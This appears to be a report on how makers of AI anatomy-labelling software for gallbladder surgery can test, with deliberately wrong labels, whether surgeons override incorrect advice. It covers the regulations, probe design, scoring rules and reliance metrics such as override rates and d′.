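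When a surgeon rejects a correct label, the device has not failed. The rejection is a use error under the FDA's definition if it could cause harm, for example if the surgeon then dissects in a more dangerous place. A rejection that only causes a short delay for an X-ray would usually not qualify. IEC 62366-1 does not require potential harm, so a harmless rejection can also count if it leads to a result the maker did not intend. Makers need to record these rejections, because a surgeon who distrusted every label would appear to perform perfectly if the test counted only how often surgeons followed wrong labels.

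### What regulators say about automation bias

Regulators recognise automation bias, but neither the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support nor Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires a test in which the system gives wrong advice. An FDA draft on AI-enabled devices comes closest to requiring one.

The decision support guidance explains which software is not regulated as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some programs that give health professionals recommendations. Among other conditions, the professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation and must not rely primarily on the recommendation. The gallbladder software analyses medical images, so it is not exempt. The guidance is still relevant because the FDA discusses in it how people use advice.

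The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) links automation bias to commission and omission errors. According to the FDA, the bias increases in urgent situations because users lack time to consider other information. The agency therefore does not exempt software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions. This weakens any safety case that relies on a surgeon checking a label within seconds. The problem is smaller for the gallbladder device, since the surgeon can usually pause before clipping.

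The FDA has narrowed the role of automation bias in this guidance. *AI in the hands of imperfect users* (Kostick-Quenet and Gerke, 2022) noted that the agency had explicitly recognised the risk in its final guidance that year. A revision of 6 January 2026 replaced the 2022 version, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley. The FDA had previously considered automation bias when deciding whether software merely supports a professional's decision, but JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the revision dropped that discussion. In the current text, issued on 29 January, automation bias still affects whether a professional can independently review a recommendation. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that their software allows such a review, but it does not ask them to test with incorrect recommendations.

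The FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is more relevant to the gallbladder device because it covers software that the agency does regulate. Henry and Forton (2026) summarise it for the consultancy Emergo by UL in *FDA’s Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions*. They write that a maker's risk analysis should consider automation bias and both too much and too little reliance on the AI, and that human-factors evaluations should assess whether users recognise when to "exclude, override or question the outputs". They add that, in some cases, a maker may also have to compare people who use the AI with people who use a similar device without it.

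Henry and Forton mention no explicit requirement to show users incorrect outputs. A manufacturer could therefore try to satisfy the draft with interviews alone, asking surgeons when they would distrust the outline but never observing whether they notice a wrong one while operating.

The draft is not binding, and the FDA marks it "not for implementation". The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* included the final version on its lower-priority list, along with the guidance on human-factors submissions that the agency completed in May 2026. The AI document was still a draft in July. Taylor reported in October that AI guidance is a priority for the 2027 fiscal year, which suggests that makers may have to wait longer for a final text.

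In the European Union, Article 14 of the Artificial Intelligence Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output. The gallbladder software would very likely be high-risk, since an outside body has to assess medical devices of this kind before sale. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reported that the EU had moved its high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, so it should apply to medical devices.

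Article 14 does not specify how a maker should prove that oversight works. A maker might present a warning about automation bias and a button that removes the outline as evidence, but a surgeon could read the warning, know where the button is and still clip the wrong duct.

Kostick-Quenet and Gerke argue that user testing of medical AI has to go beyond the usual practice, which they describe as a small set of evaluators judging an interface against usability principles. They want AI tools tested with their intended users in realistic conditions. A summative test already comes closer to this, but it shows how surgeons respond to wrong labels only if the maker includes some.

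## How is a test with deliberately wrong advisories built?

Testers add *probes* to the simulated operations to find out how surgeons respond to wrong advice. A probe is a scene in which the testers make the device give an incorrect advisory or fail to warn of a danger. The surgeon needs a fair chance of noticing the error but should have no special reason to expect it.

### Choosing an error that surgeons can catch

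A probe should copy a mistake that the software has made or could foreseeably make. Testers can find such mistakes in accuracy tests, recordings of earlier operations and complaints about similar devices. According to Cosma and colleagues, software for gallbladder anatomy can miss small structures, and it can fail when blood, smoke, scar tissue or fat obscures the view. An invented mistake may be too crude to be useful. If the software never outlines the liver as a duct, surgeons who reject such an outline might still accept the errors it does make.

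These mistakes take four main forms:

- *False reassurance* presents dangerous tissue as safe. The gallbladder device does this when it labels the common bile duct as the cystic duct.
- A *false alarm* presents safe tissue as dangerous.
- A *misplaced boundary* is partly right but extends too far, for example past the junction of the two ducts.
- *Silence* is a missing label or warning.

Each form of wrong advice needs its own test case, because people may handle one well and another badly. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave a commercial AI tool to 10 mammogram readers. The readers missed more cancers when the tool failed to mark them, but they were no less accurate on healthy breasts that the tool wrongly marked.

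Probes can also vary in how wrong the advice is. The engineers Morey, Rayo and Woods argue in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that tests should show how people respond to good, mediocre and poor AI performance. A maker could compare surgeons' responses to an outline that lies wholly on the common bile duct and one that extends a few millimetres past the junction. The small overshoot is less dangerous but may be harder to notice.

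An independent panel of experts then examines each proposed scene without the AI's advice. The members should not know the answer, and each should name the structures before hearing the others' opinions. If they can't identify the ducts, surgeons in the test have no fair chance of recognising a wrong label. Such a scene can still be used to test whether surgeons refuse to clip.

Ordinary surgeons may not see the evidence even when experts agree on it. Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026), in *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, showed 150 surgeons short recordings of bowel operations. Two recordings contained a real injury to the ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney to the bladder. Three certified surgeons had agreed on the exact seconds in which each injury happened. Of the 75 surgeons who watched without AI,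 only 22.7% recognised one of the ureter injuries and 28.0% the other. The three experts already knew about the injuries they were locating, so their agreement can make a scene look much easier than it is for surgeons who have to notice the injury themselves.

### Letting trust develop

Surgeons who have used a reliable device for months will probably trust it more than surgeons who first saw it an hour ago. To reproduce some of this trust, testers begin with a *credibility phase*, a series of scenes in which all the advice is correct. In the experiment *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues similarly made the first 10 suggestions correct and introduced wrong ones only later.

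The scenes with correct advice have to vary in difficulty. If they all show clean anatomy and the first inflamed gallbladder comes with a wrong label, surgeons may slow down because of the inflammation, and the testers could mistake this for a response to the label.

Participants receive the same accuracy figures as buyers, because testers should not make the device seem better than it is. Cosma and colleagues recommend that training include examples of false and missed detections, to teach users when not to rely on the system. Participants should see such examples only if buyers will too, because the examples would otherwise make participants warier than real users.

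When the first wrong label appears, the surgeon has had no reason to doubt the device. A surgeon who catches the error will probably inspect the next labels more closely and may catch a second error they would otherwise have missed, which is called the *first-failure effect*. A surgeon who misses the first error stays as trusting as before unless something reveals the mistake. Testers end each scene without showing what happened to the patient, because a sudden bile leak would make the surgeon more wary.

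Each surgeon has only one first encounter with a wrong label, so 30 surgeons provide 30 first encounters, however many wrong labels the testers add. Later wrong labels show whether surgeons stay alert after catching an error, and the correct labels in between show whether they have also started to reject good advice. Testers should report results for the first wrong label separately, because good results on later ones can hide a poor result on the first. The first encounter is also usually closer to ordinary practice, where wrong labels are much rarer than in any affordable test.

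Adding many probes therefore brings limited benefit, and it gives surgeons who notice the frequent errors good reason to stop trusting the device. If they do, the test no longer measures how they would treat a reliable one. Testers also need to vary where the wrong labels fall, in case participants tell colleagues which scene to watch for.

### Comparing the same scene with and without the wrong label

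To separate the effect of a wrong label from ordinary misidentification, testers need three versions of the same scene:

| Version of the scene | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Without AI | How often surgeons choose the wrong duct unaided |
| With a correct label | How often surgeons reject good advice, and how much the label helps |
| With a wrong label | How often surgeons reject bad advice |

The version without AI is necessary even when the panel finds a scene easy. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, a pilot study of gallbladder surgery, trainee surgeons with five to six years of postgraduate experience identified the surface of the gallbladder with an accuracy of only 62% without AI.

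One surgeon cannot work through all three versions in a single session without recognising the anatomy. Some researchers bring the same people back later. In Chen's mammography experiment, the readers worked first without AI and then with it six weeks later. This design needs fewer participants, and differences in skill between them don't affect the comparison. But everyone worked without AI first, so practice might explain part of any change. Surgeons may also remember a striking piece of anatomy for longer than six weeks.

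Separate groups avoid both problems but require more surgeons, and the groups have to be similar. Ryu and colleagues divided participants by whether they had led at least 30 keyhole or robotic bowel operations, then randomly assigned the surgeons in each category to recordings with or without AI. They excluded anyone who had supplied or edited the recordings.

### Should surgeons commit themselves before they see the advice?

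Some experimenters ask participants for their own judgement, then reveal the AI's advice and ask for a final decision. This shows who abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. *Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, combined six such simulations involving more than 300 medical professionals. Participants kept their initial diagnosis 72% of the time when the AI contradicted it. In surgery, *Impact of AI system on recognition for anatomical landmarks* reports that an AI display changed participants' views of gallbladder anatomy 27% of the time, a similar degree of influence.

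Asking surgeons for a judgement before showing them the advice changes the behaviour under test. They have to inspect the tissue before the label appears, whereas a surgeon using the gallbladder device can see the outline from the start and may never inspect the tissue underneath. People may also be reluctant to change an answer they have already given, which Cabitza and colleagues call self-anchoring. Both effects would probably make surgeons reject more wrong labels in the test than in practice. The six simulations cannot show how large the difference is, because none included a group that saw the advice from the start.

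In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. Because of the gap, the experts did not have to defend an answer they had just given, and the researchers could still see whose correct estimates had become wrong. However, people's estimates vary from day to day even without advice, so the AI may not have caused every reversal.

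A summative test should show the advice at the same point as the product does. The gallbladder device shows its outline continuously, so surgeons should see it from the start, and a separate group should work without it. If a device instead hid the label until the surgeon had marked a duct, the test should ask for a judgement first, because every real user would have to give one.

### Defining an override that observers can see

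An override has to be an observable action, since a surgeon may sincerely say that he doubted a label and still have clipped the duct. It also needs a deadline, the *point of no return*, after which the surgeon can no longer prevent the harm. Both depend on the error:

| Error | What a successful surgeon does | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong duct labelled as the cystic duct | Holds the clip back or places it on the right duct | A clip closes on the common bile duct |
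| "Safe" area extends over an artery | Withdraws the instrument or dissects elsewhere | The instrument reaches the artery |
| No warning near a nerve | Stops without a prompt | The instrument reaches the nerve |
| False alarm over safe tissue | Dismisses the alarm and continues | The delay begins to endanger the patient |

Before the test, the maker has to check that participants will have enough time to respond. If a robot's wrong movement becomes visible only half a second before the tool hits an artery, a failure to respond is weak evidence about the surgeon's trust. Ryu and colleagues based each deadline on the length of the injury-causing sequence, which gave periods of 10 to 18 seconds. They also repeated the analysis with two seconds added to each end of these periods, to see whether the results depended on the exact limits.

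Surgeons in that experiment could also report an injury after the recording had finished. The researchers counted these late reports as recognition but not as timely recognition, and only timely recognition resembles an override.

Hesitation alone should not change the score. A surgeon who clips the outlined duct has followed the label, even after a pause, and one who withdraws has overridden it. The pause is still worth recording because it may mean that the surgeon noticed the contradiction but could not resolve it. A late recovery, such as removing a clip before cutting the duct, counts as a failure to override in time, but it should be recorded separately because the patient would probably be better off than if the surgeon had cut the duct.

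Asking a colleague for help is good practice, but it complicates the scoring. Testers can borrow a rule from the FDA, which allows a telephone helpline in a test if real users would have one. The person answering must be outside the room and must not guide participants through the task. An actor playing the colleague could offer to come and look but give no opinion about the duct. If the surgeon then does not place the clip, the harm has been prevented and the response counts as an override with help, whereas placing the clip after calling counts as following the label.

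Testers also need to count calls for help in scenes with correct labels and in the group without AI, to identify surgeons who call whatever the screen shows.

### Realism, secrecy and consent

Recordings are cheap and show real tissue, but surgeons can only watch them, so recordings can show whether surgeons recognise an error but not whether they stop in time. To test overriding, the simulator has to let surgeons pull on the gallbladder, clear away tissue and follow a duct to its origin, and these actions must reveal the correct anatomy. If the junction of the ducts stays hidden however carefully the surgeon dissects, the panel's finding that the error is detectable no longer applies.

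The advice should look exactly as it will in the finished product. Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, asked 32 people to choose targets in a building with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants wore a headset that showed the AI's suggestions either on a small map or within the scene, as if visible through the walls. They accepted more wrong suggestions when these appeared within the scene. The task was not surgical, but the result is a reason not to test with a caption beside the picture if the product will show an outline on the tissue.

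A quiet room may also make checking too easy. Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of their images and found that the experts relied more on the AI for those images. Wrong advice did not overturn correct estimates more often under the time limit, but when it did overturn them, the final answers were further from the truth. Interruptions in a surgical test, such as a question from the anaesthetist, should be the same in every version of a scene, or testers could mistake their effect for the label's.

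The staff running the session can also give the error away, for example by leaning forward when the wrong label appears, so it is safer if nobody in the room knows which labels are wrong. Assessors can then score recordings with the label removed, so they judge the surgeon's actions without knowing what the device advised.

Participants cannot know in advance which advice is wrong, but testers can choose how much to conceal. Ryu and colleagues told surgeons that some recordings contained adverse events and others did not, which was honest but also encouraged them to look for problems. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the readers in Dratsch's mammography experiment believed the simulated suggestions came from a newly developed AI product. A maker could take a middle course by stating in the consent form that the software can make mistakes and that the testers will withhold some details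 until the end, without announcing deliberate errors.

In its guidance on testing devices in real use, the FDA advises makers to ask their institutional review board, an ethics committee for research on people, whether participants need safeguards such as consent forms. In a test with hidden errors, a surgeon who cuts the wrong duct may feel deceived or fear for his reputation. The maker can promise not to share individual results with employers and let participants withdraw their data after they learn about the errors. It then has to report how many withdraw, since those who cut the wrong duct have the strongest reason to do so.

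Testers must interview the surgeons before revealing which labels were wrong, because some surgeons who know that a label was wrong may remember doubts they did not have at the time. The interviewer asks what happened in each scene and whether anything seemed unusual. The testers then reveal the wrong labels, explain that the finished product makes fewer errors than the test version, and ask participants not to tell colleagues who have yet to take part.

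### A full protocol for the gallbladder device

The maker of the gallbladder device wants to know whether general surgeons will reject an outline on the common bile duct. It recruits 60 surgeons who regularly remove gallbladders by keyhole surgery and have no connection with the company. After sorting them by experience, it randomly assigns 30 to work with the device and 30 without it. Before the test, it sends the draft protocol to the FDA, which encourages makers to do so and can say whether the methods are acceptable.

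All 60 surgeons work through the same ten scenes on a simulator. Each scene starts with the dissection partly complete and lasts up to eight minutes. Six are ordinary operations. In the other four, called A to D, the two ducts lie close together, and the device could plausibly confuse them. Five independent specialists examine A to D without labels, and the maker keeps a scene only if at least four specialists correctly identify both ducts.

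Simulated tissue may not trigger the software's real errors, so engineers prepare the outlines in advance. They copy the colour, steadiness and delay of the finished product, and every wrong outline lies wholly on the common bile duct. The 30 surgeons with the device form two groups of 15, which see wrong labels in different scenes:

| Scenes | Group 1 with AI (15 surgeons) | Group 2 with AI (15 surgeons) | Without AI (30 surgeons) |
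|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary scenes | Correct label | Correct label | No label |
| A and B | Wrong label | Correct label | No label |
| C and D | Correct label | Wrong label | No label |

Each surgeon with the device receives eight correct labels and two wrong ones. Scenes A to D each appear in all three versions, and no surgeon sees the same anatomy twice. The device group sees 300 labels, of which 60 are wrong, and 30 of those are first failures.

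The session then runs as follows:

1. Participants in the device group receive the same training as buyers, and both groups practise on the simulator. They then take a break of at least an hour.
2. The first four scenes are ordinary ones with correct labels. They form the credibility phase.
3. The first wrong label appears in the fifth, sixth or seventh scene, and the second in the ninth or tenth. A computer chooses the positions at random and decides which of the surgeon's two wrong scenes comes first.
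4. Each surgeon without AI works through the scenes in the same order as one of the surgeons with the device, so that tiredness affects both groups equally.
5. In every scene, surgeons may dissect further, X-ray the ducts, telephone the colleague, change to a safer operation or stop. The simulator provides an X-ray image on request.
6. The scene ends when the surgeon cuts a duct, decides not to continue or runs out of time. The screen then goes blank without showing the outcome.

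Two assessors score each recording independently, by rules that the maker has fixed in advance. For scenes with a wrong label, the rules are:

| What the surgeon does | Score |
|---|---|
| Clips the true cystic duct, or decides not to clip | Override |
| Places the open clip applier around the common bile duct, then withdraws it | Override, with a close call |
| Holds back the clip and waits for the colleague | Override with help |
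| Closes a clip on the common bile duct but removes it before cutting | Failure, with late recovery |
| Cuts the common bile duct | Failure |
| Is still dissecting when time runs out | Undecided |

The assessors use the same descriptions for the surgeons without AI but record which duct they choose, because these surgeons have no label to override. When the label is correct, a surgeon who takes an X-ray and then clips the outlined duct has checked the advice and accepted it, so the assessors record a false override only if the surgeon rejects the outlined duct.

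After the tenth scene, each surgeon who used the device describes how they chose the duct in every scene, including the scenes they handled well. The maker separately reports the surgeons who avoided the common bile duct without looking at the outline and the surgeons who suspected a trick, because neither group's results show that a surgeon who trusted the device would have rejected its mistake.

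## How is an override rate calculated, and what must be reported with it?

Once the assessors have scored every scene, the maker can turn the scores into two fractions. The *override rate* is the share of incorrect advisories that surgeons reject in time to prevent harm, and the *false override rate* is the share of correct advisories that they wrongly reject:

> Override rate = incorrect advisories overridden ÷ all incorrect advisories shown
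>
> False override rate = correct advisories rejected ÷ all correct advisories shown

In the protocol for the gallbladder device, 30 surgeons see 60 wrong labels and 240 correct ones. If they override 48 of the wrong labels and 24 of the correct ones, the override rate is 80% and the false override rate is 10%.

The maker has to fix the denominators before the test, because small changes to them can flatter the result. Suppose that in six of the 12 scenes without an override, the surgeon was still dissecting when time ran out. A maker that left those six scenes out would report 48 of 54, or 89%. A surgeon who has not decided has not overridden anything, so the six belong in the denominator and not in the numerator. (The examples below assume that every surgeon reached a decision.)

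Pooling first and second encounters with wrong labels can also hide a weak result. If surgeons override 20 of 30 wrong labels on the first encounter and 28 of 30 on the second, the overall rate is still 80%, but the first-encounter rate is only 67%.

Silent probes give surgeons no advisory to reject, so they need a separate rate, which is the fraction of unflagged dangers that surgeons notice in time.

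### Two interfaces compared

Suppose the maker tests two interfaces, each with a different group of 30 surgeons. Interface A shows a plain outline. Interface B shows the same outline, always with a message beside it that the label may be wrong.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels overridden | 48 of 60 (80%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Correct labels rejected | 24 of 240 (10%) | 96 of 240 (40%) |

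Surgeons using B override more incorrect labels, but they also reject four times as many correct labels. The higher override rate therefore doesn't show that B is safer, because the message may have made surgeons suspicious of every label without helping them recognise the wrong ones.

Wrong labels are rare in practice, so this suspicion leads to more rejections of correct labels for each error it prevents. If the software labels the wrong duct in one operation in 100, then 10,000 operations contain 100 wrong labels. At the rates above, surgeons would follow 20 of them with interface A and 10 with interface B. They would also reject 990 correct labels with A and 3,960 with B. Interface B would therefore prevent ten followed errors but add 2,970 rejections of correct labels. Under the protocol's scoring rules, a rejection means that the surgeon stopped, changed the plan or chose another structure,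 so brief pauses for an X-ray are not included.

Merging both fractions into one score can hide how often people override wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. Anyone who read only the overall score might have concluded that explanations helped people catch errors.

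### Telling wrong labels from right ones

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their tendency to favor one answer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task. For the gallbladder device, the signal is a wrong label, a *hit* is overriding a wrong label, and a *false alarm* is rejecting a correct one.

The theory assumes that each label gives the surgeon some impression of mismatch between outline and tissue. This impression is usually stronger for wrong labels than for correct ones, but its strength varies within each group, forming two overlapping bell curves. The surgeon rejects a label when the perceived mismatch exceeds a personal cut-off.

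*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that in the basic model, where both curves have the same width, researchers measure this distance in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, describes where the cut-off lies. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

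> d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
>
> c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate. Z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. The two interfaces then compare as follows:

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Z(H) | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| Z(F) | −1.28 | −0.25 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.12 | 1.53 |
| Criterion, c | 0.22 | −0.51 |

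Surgeons using A distinguish wrong labels from correct ones better than surgeons using B, although they override fewer wrong ones. Surgeons using B have a lower criterion, meaning that they need less evidence to reject a label. The model predicts that if surgeons using A became as suspicious as those using B and rejected 40% of correct labels, they would override about 97% of wrong ones. If surgeons using B rejected only 10% of correct labels, they would override about 60% of wrong ones.

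An interface can move the criterion without changing accuracy. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a theme. The signal in their study was the theme, not an AI error. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the interfaces, but people who received AI recommendations needed less evidence than people without AI to say that the theme was present. They therefore made a different mix of mistakes, which comparing accuracy alone would not have shown.

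A maker should treat d′ as a summary and report both fractions beside it. The measure assumes two curves of equal width, and it can't be calculated when either fraction is 0% or 100%, because Z is then infinite. Two wrong labels per surgeon are too few to give a meaningful d′ for any individual. The result also depends on which correct labels are counted. Of the 240 in the protocol, 180 come from ordinary scenes and 60 from the four difficult scenes in which wrong labels also appear. If half of the 24 false overrides with interface A fell in those 60, the false override rate on comparable anatomy would be 20%, and d′ would drop from 2.12 to 1.68. The higher figure would partly reflect how easily surgeons can tell a clear gallbladder from a confusing one.

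### What the surgeon thought before the advice

Neither fraction shows whether the label changed anyone's mind. For that, many researchers keep a three-step record of a person's first judgement, the advice and the final judgement. Each can be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. Suppose the surgeons using interface A had pointed to the cystic duct before each label appeared, and that 10% of these first judgements were wrong:

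| First judgement | Label | Final judgement | What the surgeon did | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Kept a correct judgement | 46 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Switched to the wrong duct | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Found the right duct despite the label | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Kept a mistake that matched the label | 4 |
| Right | Right | Right | Kept a correct judgement that matched the label | 210 |
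| Right | Right | Wrong | Abandoned a correct judgement | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted the correction | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Kept a mistake despite the label | 18 |

The eight judgements in the second row are the clearest sign of automation bias, because the surgeons had the right answer and gave it up. Rosbach and colleagues measure automation bias the same way and report a rate of about 7% among pathology experts. Such percentages are comparable only if their denominators match. The eight judgements here are 15% of the 54 correct first judgements that were followed by a wrong label, 13% of all wrong labels and 3% of all labels.

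Cabitza and colleagues instead express automation bias as the logarithm of an odds ratio, which compares the odds of the second pattern with the odds of the first. In this example it is about −1.9, which is negative because surgeons kept many more correct judgements than they gave up. Some surgeons can still be misled when the value is negative.

The terms over-reliance and under-reliance have the same difficulty with denominators. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found several competing definitions. In what they call the traditional view, over-reliance is any acceptance of wrong advice, and under-reliance is any rejection of correct advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, count only cases in which the first judgement differed from the advice. The same surgeons get very different results:

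| Measure | Calculation | Result | Needs a first judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance, traditional | 12 ÷ 60 | 20% | No |
| Over-reliance after disagreement | 8 ÷ 54 | 15% | Yes |
| Under-reliance, traditional | 24 ÷ 240 | 10% | No |
| Under-reliance after disagreement | 18 ÷ 24 | 75% | Yes |
| Agreement rate: final judgements that match the label | 228 ÷ 300 | 76% | No |
| Switch rate: changes to the label after disagreement | 14 ÷ 78 | 18% | Yes |

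The traditional measures restate the two basic fractions. Over-reliance is 100% minus the override rate, and under-reliance is the false override rate. Agreement and switching are weaker measures because they don't account for whether the advice was right. The 14 switches, for example, include eight harmful and six helpful ones. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, call agreement and switching insufficient. In their four medical studies, with 330 clinicians, agreement with the AI reached 81%, while the AI's influence on decision quality varied widely.

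Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a measure in two parts. They leave out the four patterns in which the first judgement and the advice agree, since nobody can then tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Two ratios remain:

> Relative self-reliance = correct first judgements kept ÷ correct first judgements that met wrong advice
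>
> Relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements corrected ÷ wrong first judgements that met correct advice

For interface A, relative self-reliance is 46 of 54 (85%) and relative AI reliance is 6 of 24 (25%). The ideal for both is 100%, but Schemmer and colleagues do not expect people to reach it, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could recognise.

Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows why the two parts should be reported together. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, then saw AI advice that was wrong half the time. When the advice came without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues read as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But relative AI reliance was only 30%, meaning that participants kept their own answer in 70% of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong. They were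 hardly more likely to resist bad advice than good advice, so a general reluctance to change their answers explains the 72% better than an ability to recognise wrong advice does.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger set of data, with more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they rejected wrong advice 80% of the time but adopted correct advice only 34% of the time. Using signal detection theory, the researchers concluded that people were too poor at telling right advice from wrong and also gave advice too little weight overall.

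Measures that require a surgeon's judgement before the AI gives its advice work poorly for fast surgical action. The gallbladder device shows its outline from the start, so asking for a judgement first would change how surgeons use it. A surgeon whose instrument is approaching an artery cannot stop to record an opinion before an alert sounds. The measures work better for joint replacement planning software, because a surgeon could mark the landmarks on a scan before seeing the software's version. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a first judgement and 20 used novices, so most experience with these measures comes from conditions unlike an operation.

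### What surgeons would have done without the advice

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that researchers know what each person would have predicted without AI, so they can compare that person's aided and unaided performance. When surgeons cannot give a judgement before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can instead use the average performance of a separate group working without AI.

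In the protocol, 30 surgeons work through the four difficult scenes without labels, which gives 120 results. Suppose they clip the common bile duct in 12, or 10%. The surgeons using interface A see wrong labels in the same scenes 60 times and also clip the common bile duct 12 times, or 20%. Only the difference of 10 percentage points is attributable to the advice. About six of the 12 wrong clips would probably have happened anyway, because the anatomy is deceptive. (With numbers this small, chance could also account for part of the difference.)

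The meaning of an 80% override rate depends on how often surgeons make the same error without the AI. If unaided surgeons clipped the wrong duct 20% of the time, the wrong label would have made no difference on average. If they did so 1% of the time, the label would account for nearly all the errors.

The difference between the groups is a net figure, so it cannot identify which surgeons the label misled. In the three-step record, eight correct judgements became wrong and two wrong ones became right, but a comparison of groups shows only the net increase of six wrong judgements.

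Correct labels need the same comparison, because a device that causes some errors may prevent more. In the invented record, six surgeons' judgements improved after a correct label and six got worse, so correct labels brought no net gain, and the override rate does not show this. Berger and colleagues' estimates imply that, in their datasets, advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 5.3 when it was wrong. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, the advice improved accuracy overall.

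The maker needs both the total and the difference for the safety case. The total, 20%, is how often the surgeon's check fails to stop a wrong label, for any reason. The difference, 10 percentage points, is how much of that failure a better interface might remove without making the anatomy easier to read.

### Errors by type, severity and user group

An override rate averaged over different kinds of error can hide how often surgeons accept the dangerous kind. For example, a device might colour tissue as safe or hazardous. If surgeons dismiss 39 of 40 false alarms but reject the advice in only 9 of 20 cases where the device colours an artery as safe to cut, they override 48 of 60 wrong advisories, again 80%. Yet they accept 11 of the 20 errors that could cause serious bleeding. A manufacturer could raise the overall rate by adding more false alarms to the test.

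Errors of the same type also vary in severity. Of 12 surgeons who clip the common bile duct, some may remove the clip at once and others may cut the duct. Both outcomes count equally as failures in the override rate, so the report should give the number of each outcome, along with the number of close calls counted as successes. Conditions can change how severe errors are without changing how often they occur, as time pressure did in Rosbach and colleagues' study of pathology experts. A severity-weighted average would be a poor substitute for these counts because ten brief delays might count as much as one severed duct.

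User groups need separate results for the same reason that the FDA wants separate participants. If 20 experienced surgeons override 38 of their 40 wrong labels and ten less experienced surgeons override 10 of their 20, the pooled rate is again 80%, but the groups' rates are 95% and 50%. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology experts with more professional experience depended less on the AI. Experience may not protect against every effect of an interface, though. In Benk and Miller's study, people who knew more about the task were better at recognising the themes, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion. Benk and Miller describe this as evidence that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but their participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, which is limited support for such a strong claim.

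### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

Asking surgeons how much they trust the device measures an attitude, so it can't replace a test with wrong labels. Schemmer and colleagues define reliance as a behavior. In their hotel-review experiment, explanations raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, but average trust barely changed, at 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them on a seven-point scale.

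Trust and behaviour are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on an AI system correlated with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) had 36 trained military personnel search sonar images for threats, with automatic cues, while they stayed awake for more than 24 hours. Their detection accuracy remained stable, but their trust in the cues declined.

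Trust ratings can still help explain a result. Srinivasan and Thomason asked doctors to rate their trust in a simulated diagnostic assistant after every case. The doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These doctors learned the right answer after each case, so their trust could follow the assistant's recent accuracy. Surgeons in the gallbladder test never see that record. The maker could ask surgeons for a rating after the last scene, when the question can't make them more cautious during the test, and use it in the interviews. The rating should not alter any score.

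## What have experiments with surgeons found?

On average, AI labels help surgeons find anatomy. Older experiments suggest that surgeons who follow a guidance display can miss things it does not show. But no published experiment appears to have deliberately given surgeons wrong advice and counted how often they overrode it. The closest evidence comes from studies in which the software made unplanned mistakes, and researchers have rarely separated surgeons' responses to those mistakes from their responses to correct advice.

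### Average benefit from anatomy labels

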